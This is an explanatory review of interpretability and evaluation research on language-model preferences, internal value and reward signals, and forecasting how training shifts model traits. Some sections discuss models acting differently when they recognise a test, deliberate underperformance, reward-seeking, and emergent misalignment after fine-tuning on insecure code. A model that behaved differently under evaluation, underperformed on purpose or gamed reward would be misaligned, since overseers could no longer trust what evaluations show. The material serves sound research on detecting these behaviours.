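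To separate the bias from the content, let s(c, r) be the evaluator's score when the chosen reply comes first and the rejected one second, with a positive score favouring the first. Then

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

Suppose the content part of the evaluator's score is −0.5, which wrongly favours the rejected reply, and the order part is +1.26, its average in Kirin's test. With the chosen reply first, the total is 0.76, which the old test counted as correct. Swapping the replies changes the content part to +0.5, so the total is 1.76 and the evaluator again picks the first reply, which is now the rejected one. The content part alone identifies the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs.

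Kirin had checked for order effects in the first version by swapping the replies in 100 pairs and correlating the scores before and after. This check couldn't detect the bias, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the result of −0.94 looked healthy. The bias also made accuracy seem to peak at 95.2% after the second pass through the data and fall to 62.4% by the fifth, and Kirin credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping at the right moment. Averaged over both orders, accuracy rose slightly from 63.7% to 65.3% without peaking.

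The linear probe's high score came from leakage between training and test data. For each pair of replies, Kirin computed the difference between their activations, Δ, and added a second row containing −Δ with the opposite label. Kirin then split the rows at random, so the test set contained exact negatives of training rows. Because w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ), a probe that fitted a training row automatically got its negative right. When both rows from each pair are kept on the same side of the split and the third mistake is also corrected, the probe picks the preferred reply in 61.5% of new pairs.

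Similar leakage pushed the accuracy of another probe, which labelled single replies as chosen or rejected, down to 21.75%, far below chance. About three quarters of its test replies had a partner in the training data from the same conversation with the opposite label, so the probe tended to give each test reply its partner's label. Kirin had read the gap between the two probes as evidence that Ouro stores preference as a comparison between replies. After the corrections, the single-reply probe ranks pairs almost as well as the other probe, at 60.8%. No linear probe could have settled the question, because its score for the difference between two replies equals the difference between their separate scores.

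Keeping each pair on one side of the train-test split is enough for HH-RLHF. But most studies of a model's own preferences use the same option in many pairs, so the researcher also has to keep each option on one side. Mazeika and colleagues probably didn't do this in their test on 500 outcomes.

The third mistake made preferences look harder to read. In the second version, Kirin cut long conversations to their first 384 tokens, but the two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply. In 649 of 8,000 test pairs, the probe therefore received identical inputs and gave a score of exactly zero. Kirin counted these ties as errors, which lowered the accuracy of a probe that used all four passes through the layers to 56.5%. Counting ties as half right raises it to 60.6%, and so does keeping the end of each conversation instead of the beginning.

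The remaining signal is real but weak. Picking the longer reply is right in 51.8% of pairs, and a regression on differences in length and in the size of the activations reaches 52.9%. These baselines are easy to beat, and Kirin didn't include the one Gilg and colleagues used, a probe fitted to a separate text encoder. The text alone might therefore account for much of the remaining accuracy.

### When the answer depends on the form of the question

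Even in a careful test, a model's apparent values can depend on the format of the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

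They found similar instability in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated them. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions. Rating the letters separately instead of side by side affected three, and asking for reasons before the rating also affected three. Asking for reasons is more than a trivial change because it gives the model more text to work from, but a probe fitted to answers given without reasons would still have to work when the model gives reasons first.

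Khan and colleagues also revisited Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality, comparing 11 countries in pairs. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the question format, which may go too far. Training could have taught GPT-4o to pick the neutral answer when asked to compare the value of lives, yet left some tendency to favour one country when no neutral answer is available. Their experiment can't distinguish this from real indifference. Either way, a probe trained on the forced choices would predict a ranking of countries that disappears when the questionnaire includes a fifth, neutral option.

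The reply format also affects how strong a model's preferences between tasks appear. In a small forum study, a researcher had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between twelve options: five tasks that Claude Opus 4 had strongly favoured, five harmful ones it had strongly disfavoured, doing nothing, and doing anything they liked. The models replied either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. Whether each task rated above or below doing nothing was the same in both formats and for both models, but the size of the difference varied, sometimes by more than the measurement error.

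Agreement on the sign is easy to reach when the tasks include both designing a pandemic virus and inventing a whimsical sea creature. The differences in size are harder to interpret. The researcher used a Bradley–Terry model, in which more consistent choices spread the ratings out, so a format that makes answers less random can do this without changing what the language model prefers. Free-text replies also let the models refuse to choose between two harmful tasks, which left less data on the tasks they liked least. Predicting the order of a model's preferences is therefore safer than predicting their strength.

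The researcher also offered Haiku two tasks in sequence. Its ratings of the sequences correlated with the sums of the individual ratings, but it rated many single tasks above doing nothing and sequences of those same tasks below doing nothing. A probe that reads each task on its own would miss this reversal.

### When a general answer mispredicts a particular choice

A model's choices in concrete scenarios can also differ from the principles it states. *Alignment Revisited* used 23 general questions, each with two competing principles as possible answers, and several concrete scenarios for each question. It used ten paraphrases of each general question to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, then measured how often the model's choices in the scenarios agreed with that principle. The two frequencies differed by 37 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and by about 36 for Gemini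 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the paper left it out of the comparison.

Some of this gap is noise. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. A model that answered everything by tossing a coin would show an average gap of about 18 points if each frequency came from ten answers. The observed gaps are about twice that.

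The researchers also had to decide which choices count as contradictions. For example, GPT answered that people choosing a partner put attractiveness ahead of money. When playing a man, it picked the more attractive woman, but when playing a woman, it picked the man with the higher income. The question was about people in general, so the woman's choice doesn't contradict the answer. GPT also answered that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, but chose not to swerve a car into two people to save five. A strict utilitarian would swerve, but GPT's first answer only covered trading one life for five.

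In the dating example, when asked to justify Kate's choice, GPT gave compatibility as the reason and never mentioned gender, which was what the researchers had changed. Someone predicting GPT's next choice from that explanation would have looked at the wrong variable.

### Preferences that don't produce effort

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences predict how well it performs, and found no improvement when success would fund an outcome that the model favoured. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, includes a prompt in which the model enters an essay competition on whether cities should expand bike lanes at the expense of street parking. If its essay wins, a sponsor will fund a project that saves 60 giant pandas. In the matched prompt, the sponsor will fund something from the other end of the model's ranking.

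Three language models judged 8,400 such pairs. The win rate for favoured outcomes was close to one half (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A benefit of a few percentage points is possible, but not one comparable to the effect of telling the models to try hard. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a prompt with no stated outcome.

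Urging the models to do better improved their work on these writing tasks, so they weren't already doing their best. But similar urging made no difference on three standard benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. Zhou and Ackerman therefore had to look for tasks where the models normally leave room for improvement, and their result covers only such tasks.

Harmful outcomes did lower quality. When the sponsor would fund something like bioweapons research and the model didn't refuse, its version won only 40.5% of comparisons against a version with no stated outcome. Models also did significantly better work for the preferred outcome in the pairs with the largest utility gaps, but this effect came entirely from political policies, and Zhou and Ackerman attribute it to worse work for policies the models disliked. Strong aversions might therefore predict the quality of a model's work,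 even though strong preferences for an outcome don't.

Another reader objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did change the models' behaviour, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point shows that the models took the sponsor's outcome into account, but not that they believed the scenario. Training to avoid helping with bioweapons might affect a model's work even in an obvious fiction, whereas a favourable outcome might matter only if the model believed in it. The second point is stronger, although a model may not write down everything that influences it.

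A third reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that preferences do drive behaviour. The paper found that models' reports of their motivation aligned with the tasks they chose. The researchers offered 1,500 pairs of tasks, told the model to do one task from each pair, and stopped the run once the model had announced and briefly justified its choice. The reply was that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will perform. The experiment also concerns which task a model picks, while the essay competition keeps the task fixed and varies only what success would bring about.

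Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that they didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and that other preferences or settings might give different results. They also had no human comparison, so nobody knows how much harder people would work on a short essay for the sake of 60 pandas. They nevertheless conclude that preferences of this kind are probably not a safety concern. That doesn't follow from a result about effort. A model that writes no better for the sake of an outcome can still promote it by recommending it, as the donation advice that Slama and colleagues collected suggests.

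### Models that recognise a test

Most measurements of preference are easy to recognise as tests. Few users ask a chatbot whether to save people of one nationality or another and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". In the forum study of task ratings, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes dismissed a choice between two harmful tasks as a test of whether it would cooperate.

Awareness of being tested seems to affect newer models' choices more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses evidence from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to its actions. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated a connection to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three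 earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, or by how much.

Models that choose differently under evaluation are a serious problem for predicting preferences, because the usual tests of a probe can't detect the difference. Suppose a model picks wholesome tasks whenever it classifies a prompt as an evaluation and is less selective otherwise. The fitted utilities then describe its behavior in prompts it classifies as evaluations, and a probe learns to predict those utilities. The probe will also do well on new tasks and topics, as long as the model's choices there come from similar questionnaires. It will be wrong only in ordinary use, where nobody has measured the utilities.

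Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting choices in settings that look like ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did little better than chance at distinguishing realistic staged coding sessions from real ones. This may not hold for newer models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who tested frontier models before release for the British government's AI Security Institute, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

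### Checks for a sound prediction

Researchers can guard against most of the other errors with five fairly cheap checks.

1. Measure the test options in a separate run. Within a single run, a lucky win for a training task can also be an unlucky loss for a test task, which links the errors in the two sets of utilities. Ideally, another run should use a different question format, because repeating the same format also repeats its biases.

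2. Leave out whole topics when fitting the probe. An option can be new to the probe and still closely resemble dozens of training examples. Researchers should also count how many options appear on both sides of the split, and the answer should be zero.

3. Compare the probe with one that sees only the text. The text encoder should be a strong one, since a probe can easily beat a rule based on length while still relying on the topic.

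4. Present each pair in both orders, and report accuracy after averaging the two scores. This applies to the model's choices as well as to any readout that sees both options at once.

5. Fix the prediction in advance, along with the rule for judging it. Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they collect data, because so many defensible formats are available that someone could pick whichever gives the desired result.

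Kirin's last experiment shows how the fifth check works. Kirin wanted to know whether a small nonlinear network that reads both replies together does better than one that scores each reply separately. Before fitting either network, Kirin decided to call a lead real only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero, and to rule out a lead of more than one point only if the interval lay entirely below one. The lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which met neither condition, so the question remains unresolved. Without these conditions, Kirin could have presented the result as weak support for the original theory or as evidence against it.

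## Internal signals of value and reward

Researchers fitted the preference probes to a model's choices, so a probe's success shows only that something in the activations correlates with those choices. Researchers also start from signals defined without reference to the model's choices, such as the pleasantness of a passage or the chance of solving a maths problem, and test whether they predict or change what the model does.

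Reward is an obvious candidate for an internal signal that predicts preferences. Chat models usually go through reinforcement learning, which gives each output a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A model trained this way might carry an estimate of how well its current output will score. It might also try to get high scores, but that doesn't follow from having the estimate, and nearly all the evidence so far is about the estimate.

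### Recovering the feedback behind a model's training

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2024) was an early attempt to use a model's activations to recover the feedback that had shaped it. The researchers trained three small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a published list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), so the researchers knew exactly how much each word contributed. "Marvelous" was rated 2.9 and "despised" was rated −1.7.

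They picked the five layers whose weights had changed most during training, passed the activations there through sparse autoencoders, and fitted a linear probe. They trained the probe to predict how far the activations moved when "That movie was okay" became "That movie was great". They made the distance negative when the last word became "awful" instead. If the model had absorbed the word list, the probe should predict higher values for words with higher ratings.

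The relationship was very weak. The researchers measured it with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that the probe puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The best result was 0.093, for Pythia-160m, which means the probe ordered only about 55% of pairs correctly. The results for the other two models were indistinguishable from chance. Yet the probes gave 76% to 82% of positive words a positive score, and 84% to 92% of negative words a negative one. These results are hard to reconcile because, with equal numbers of positive and negative words, getting the sign right that often should put about two thirds of pairs in the right order.

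Marks and colleagues also trained some models to prefer the more helpful and harmless reply in each pair, and others to prefer the more toxic one. Probes then distinguished positive examples from negative ones with at least 99.8% accuracy.

That accuracy is poor evidence about what the models learned. The examples were rewrites that differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, and a probe could probably detect those differences in a model that had received no feedback. The accuracy would also be the same whether training had rewarded or punished toxicity, because swapping the labels only flips the sign of every coefficient in the probe. Probing each model before the feedback as well would have helped, since a pattern that the feedback created should be weaker or absent before it.

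An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. GPT-4 judged which autoencoder features were relevant to the film-review task. When the researchers set those features to zero, the average reward of Pythia-160m's reviews fell from 1.95 to 1.69, though another model's didn't change. Later researchers have looked for signals broader than the value of individual words, and have relied much more on interventions.

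### One axis for what is good and what is true

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. At layer 28, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision.

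Steering along the direction also made the model rate news headlines as more positive or more negative. It shifted the model's choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana", and it changed answers to factual questions. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in eight models from four families.

The model's reasoning changed along with its answers. When the researchers steered it towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and then gave the wrong answer. When asked whether toads are frogs, it stressed their differences when steered in one direction and their shared classification when steered in the other. The reasons a model gives may therefore be a poor guide to its choices, because the judgement may produce the reasons. However, the experiments show this only under artificial steering.

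Lu and colleagues conclude that judgements of value and truth converge on a shared axis, but the match is looser than it appears from their main figures. They derived a separate truth direction from questions about the order of letters. When they projected the same activations onto both directions, the projections had a correlation of 0.995. The directions had a correlation of only 0.64, so they point roughly 50 degrees apart. For a direction derived from pleasant and unpleasant words, the corresponding figures were 0.964 and 0.556. Projections can correlate more strongly than directions when activations fall into two clusters, one for each answer, because any direction that separates the clusters puts the examples in nearly the same order.

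In each of these tasks, the direction also runs from rejecting to accepting (from "oppose" to "support", "negative" to "positive" and "wrong" to "right"), so it may indicate mainly that the model is about to say yes. The researchers tested whether it predicted the model's own answers about letter order better than it predicted the correct ones. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the smallest Qwen model, the AUC was 0.999 for the model's answers and 0.719 for the correct answers, as expected from a signal of agreement. For the largest, it was 0.938 for the model's answers and 0.999 for the correct ones, so the signal followed the truth more closely than the model's replies did.

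This mixing makes preferences harder to read. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe also gave true statements higher scores than false ones, so a high score for a task could mean that the model favours the task or just that it agrees with something in the description. A researcher could separate these by writing requests for tasks the model likes that rest on a false claim, and requests for tasks it dislikes that contain only true claims. A probe that tracks preference should score the first kind higher. Steering needs a similar check, because steering meant to make a task more attractive might also make the model accept false statements.

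### Steering that leaves no trace in the text

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether the valence of a model's internal state, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is, affects the model's later choices. They had Claude write 448 short first-person passages, half about states such as contentment and relief and half about states such as dread and frustration. They then computed a valence vector for each model by subtracting the average activations on the negative passages from the average on the positive ones and removing the main directions of variation in neutral text.

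In each session, the model "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visited each place six times and wrote a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steered along the valence vector only during the visits to one zone. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue.

Positive steering made the model more likely to pick the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. But steering also changed the text the model wrote. Under negative steering, OLMo-2-32B wrote about flickering lights and an oppressive silence, and that text alone might lead a reader to pick the other zone.

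So Berg and Kaiser ran a second version, in which the model wrote every passage without steering. They then ran the finished transcript through the model again, steering only on the turns about one zone. For each token, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values in the KV cache, and later attention steps use them to look back at that token. The words were the same in every condition and steering was off during the choice, so the earlier steering could affect the choice only through this cache.

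They measured the model's choice with a margin,

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and the hidden effect with the difference

Δm = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

In one session with OLMo, full positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, so Δm was 1.75. If the two zones are the only possible answers, the steered zone's probability rises from about 86% to 97%. The model picked the same zone either way, so a shift of this size doesn't always change the choice.

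Δm rose with steering strength in five of the seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these models, vectors for other contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, had smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so steering doesn't simply make a zone's name more likely to appear. The effect also occurred when the model's replies about the zones were empty.

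The effect wasn't robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Gemma tended to avoid the steered zone whatever the direction of the steering. This is surprising, because Gilg and colleagues used steering to control the same model's choices between tasks almost completely. The difference may be partly due to the layer, since Berg and Kaiser added their vector at layer 31, beyond the range where Gilg and colleagues' steering worked.

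Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered on those passages instead. The model's own choice moved about as much as before. The ratio of the two effects was 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models they tested, although it varied more with other wordings of the question. If the injected state were something like the model's own feeling, it should have mattered who made the visits. In another version, with both kinds of visit in one conversation, steering also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. The simplest interpretation is that steering marks the zone as good or bad, and the model applies that mark to anyone who has to choose.

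Berg and Kaiser looked for the effect in versions of OLMo released from several stages of its training. It was nearly absent in the base model, small after training on example replies, and close to its final size after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely. The valence vector hardly changed, with cosine similarities above 0.995 between stages. Berg and Kaiser conclude that preference training connected an existing representation to choice, and they compare this with Han, Chalmers and Izmailov's finding that reinforcement learning uses an existing direction to separate rewarded from punished sequences of actions. However, the text of the passages also had little effect on the base model's choices, so some of the change may come from the model learning to answer this kind of question at all.

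In the last experiment, OLMo had access to three tools. One applied an undocumented "adjustment" to its next response, another cleared it, and the third only logged a short note. The adjustment was valence steering. OLMo cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength negative steering on about 21%, compared with 4% to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. It showed little tendency to add positive steering. After two turns under full positive steering, it applied more in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% in conversations with no steering.

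The asymmetry is striking, but the negative steering was still on when OLMo decided whether to clear it. A vector built from passages about frustration and dread might make the model write as though something had gone wrong, and using a reset tool would be a natural continuation of such a text. Steering with random directions doesn't control for this. A better test would give the tools neutral names and let the model choose between them with steering off.

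### Expected success and surprise

Expected reward is easier to define precisely than a pleasant state. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation s, written V(s), is the total reward to expect from that point on. If a correct final answer to a maths problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, V(s) is the probability that the model will get the answer right, given what it has written so far. The prediction error compares each step with what the model could have expected beforehand:

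δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward at this step, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight.

Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of solving a problem and then makes a sign error, which lowers its chance to 0.2. No reward has arrived yet, so with γ = 1,

δ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

If the model recovers and gets the answer right, the reward is 1 and no further reward is expected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The two errors add up to 0.4, which is the difference between the final reward and the original expectation.

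In animal brains, some neurons respond to the value of an available option, and dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for counterparts of both kinds of neuron in language models. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in the residual stream.

To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues had a model answer many problems and graded its final answers. They then trained a small two-layer network to estimate V(s) from the residual stream at one layer, minimizing the squared prediction errors over each answer. They ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting each one to this network and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Predictions remained about as good with 99% of the neurons removed, and they call the remaining ones value neurons.

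Before a model had written anything, value neurons predicted whether it would succeed with an average AUC of 0.67 across four small models and two sets of questions. The models' stated confidence scored 0.52 and question length scored 0.62. For one model, question length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both sets. The comparison slightly favours the value neurons because it uses their best-performing pruning level. At the end of an answer, their AUC was mostly above 0.8.

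These results don't show that only a few neurons carry the information. Neurons in the residual stream can be redundant, so a small subset might predict success well even if hundreds of others could do the same. Showing that only a few neurons carry it would require the selected 1% to predict success much better than a random 1%.

The researchers used a similar method to look for dopamine neurons. They split each answer into paragraphs, had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each one, and used the share of correct completions as V. δ was the change in V from one paragraph to the next. They trained a second small network to predict δ from the average activations in the paragraph, and pruned it in the same way. They kept only paragraphs where δ was above 0.3 or below −0.3.

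In the published examples, one neuron in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is much weaker. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across all layers, and it fell to 0.15 when the threshold was 0.1 instead of 0.3. The predictions still improved accuracy. When three models wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted δ, they solved an average of 72.3% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative method and 66.1% for choosing a candidate at random.

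### What happens without the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of the 7-billion-parameter model to zero. Its accuracy on MATH500 is normally 75.2%. It fell to 37.0% when they did this in layer 2, 13.6% in layer 3, 29.4% in layer 4 and 1.2% in layer 5. Zeroing a random 1% changed it by less than two percentage points. They also tried the layer 2 deletion on other tests:

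| Test | Type | Normal accuracy | Without value neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the deleted neurons might be specific to reward, but the tests also differ in length. A maths solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and one slip can ruin it, while recalling a fact takes only a few tokens. Any damage that slightly raises the error rate per token would produce a similar pattern. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and say that an independent preregistered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results. They say they have not resolved whether a probe trained on different answers would select different neurons, or whether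 the selected neurons overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

Deleting value neurons in early layers also disrupted the example dopamine neuron in layer 5, but this experiment deleted 20% of the neurons in a larger model. Since deleting 1% of a layer can almost destroy a model's ability to do mathematics, it would be surprising if later activations still tracked the model's progress.

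The evidence for transfer is better. A value network trained on MATH500 predicted success on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for question length. The positions of the value neurons also overlapped between datasets. Qwen-2.5-7B shared about 44% of its top 1% of value neurons with each of two versions of it that had gone through different reinforcement learning procedures, when chance would give about 1%. This suggests that the signal existed before reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that unrelated models use the same neurons, because all three models share an origin.

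### Representing success and seeking reward

A model can represent its expected success without wanting to succeed, just as a chess commentator can estimate who will win without favouring either player. Such an estimate helps a language model predict text, because a derivation with a mistake is more likely to end in a correction or a wrong answer. This could explain why the original Qwen model already had value neurons.

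Xu and colleagues motivate their search with a formula for an ideal agent that maximises reward while keeping some randomness in its actions. Its probability π of taking action a in situation s satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ

where Q(s, a) is the agent's value after taking a, and τ sets the amount of randomness. Such an agent's probabilities therefore carry information about value. But the reverse doesn't follow. For any model at all, one can define Q(s, a) as τ log π(a | s) and set V(s) to zero, and the formula holds. A model that picked words by rolling dice would satisfy it too.

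Evidence that a model seeks reward has to distinguish reward from whatever usually earns it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the correct answer is always the rewarded one, so the value neurons could represent the chance of being right rather than reward. The researchers could test this by telling a model that a faulty grader accepts a particular wrong answer. If the neurons represent reward, their estimate should rise as the model moves towards that answer. To show that the model seeks reward, the researchers would also have to raise the estimate artificially for one of two options and find that the model chooses it. Deleting the neurons shows at most that the model needs them to do mathematics.

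Lu and colleagues' experiments involve no reward. They would need to add a similar conflict, in which the model must endorse a statement it judges false to get a high score, and their axis would have to follow the score. Berg and Kaiser built their vector from descriptions of human moods. They would need to show that high scores produce the same state and that a model gives up something else to get it. OLMo's indifference to positive steering suggests otherwise, though it is only one model.

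Marks and colleagues see the difficulty as telling whether a model is seeking reward or acting out of habit. A model might keep writing cheerful film reviews only because training rewarded them. Researchers can test this by changing the scoring rule so that gloomy reviews score better, and telling the model about the change. A model that seeks reward should then start writing gloomy reviews, while one acting out of habit should keep writing cheerful ones. A model trained to exploit known biases in reward models would be a good subject for this test, because researchers already know which behaviour to watch.

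A value signal could help investigators even if no model seeks reward. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the signal and a model's behaviour might reveal that the model is behaving differently because it is being tested. For example, a model might keep failing problems even though its value neurons indicate a high chance of success. They haven't tried this, and it may miss deliberate failure because they define V(s) as the chance that the model will succeed given how it actually behaves. If a model is going to fail on purpose, an accurate estimate of its success should also be low.

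## Forecasting how training will change a model's tendencies

Developers train a model in several stages, and a probe fitted before one stage can fail after it, as the assistant's probe did on Gilg and colleagues' sadistic Qwen. A forecast of what a stage of training will do would be more useful. A forecaster can inspect the current model, the data it will be trained on, or the first part of the training run.

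During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning on example replies, and then preference optimisation on pairs of replies. Either of these later stages could bring out or suppress a tendency that formed during pretraining.

### Trait directions in early pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its pretraining.

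A model at this stage can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had it continue a text about a character called Alex. One version described Alex as intent on causing harm, and the other as kind and ethical. Both then put Alex in an everyday situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept the coherent ones that showed the intended character. They averaged the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of those continuations and took the difference:

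v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the average for the evil Alex and h̄₋ is the average for the kind one. Anything the two sets share, such as wallets and Alex's name, roughly cancels. This leaves the trait and anything that tends to accompany it in text, such as a grim tone.

Each direction was tested by steering the model with it on neutral prompts and measuring how much the trait score rose. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo's pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, but earlier checkpoints couldn't write well enough to supply the continuations needed to find them. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering for humour had little effect even at the end of pretraining.

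Directions from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, though later ones worked better. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining. That is well above chance, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, but it means the directions changed considerably over the rest of pretraining. Even the finished base model has no single evil direction. When the researchers elicited the trait with stories or dialogues instead of character descriptions, the resulting vectors all worked, even though their cosine similarities to one another were below 0.5.

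The later stages changed how strongly these directions affected the model's output. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impolite direction, perhaps because the example replies were polite. The evil and sycophantic directions lost most of their effect during preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning then made little further difference. Berg and Kaiser found that preference optimisation instead increased their valence vector's influence on an earlier OLMo model's choices. In both cases, the direction already existed before preference optimisation changed its effect.

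In a second model, Apertus-8B, most early directions also steered the chat version, but directions for evil found during the first 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect.

### Why steering is not forecasting

If a developer finds an evil direction v early in training, the finished model could probably produce malicious text, as expected of a model trained on the internet. A forecast also needs to estimate how often the model will do so when nobody steers it. The direction v isn't enough for that estimate, because a model that is never malicious and one that always is could have the same v and differ only in where their activations usually lie along it.

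Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that during pretraining, the model generally became better at writing as the evil Alex when prompted, but vectors from checkpoints that did this poorly could steer as strongly as vectors from later ones. A vector taken from a base model is also the same whether or not its developers later use preference optimisation, which makes a large difference to the result.

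To test a forecast, researchers also need several training runs that turn out differently, and this study had only one run for each of two models. They could, for example, pretrain twenty models on different mixtures of text and check whether an early measurement correctly ranks them by how malicious they eventually become.

How strongly steering produces a trait also doesn't predict how far the trait will spread through training. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to give unsafe medical advice, updating only three neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the unsafe behaviour spread to other topics. For the same amount of unsafe medical advice, updating early layers generally caused more spread than updating late ones, and the spread declined almost steadily with depth. Steering the same model produced the most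 unsafe answers at the middle layers, and its spread to other topics showed no consistent trend with depth. Steering would therefore have misled a developer who used it to decide which layers were safe to train.

### Which features reveal emergent misalignment

This kind of spread is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training.

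They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ran the models on 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen after training and kept the top 1,000. Then they steered with each one and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most effective feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but the steering results are stronger evidence that the feature matters, because the researchers had picked it partly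 for rising in nine of those misaligned models.

They also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic-persona feature's activation had already risen substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, where the misalignment score was still zero.

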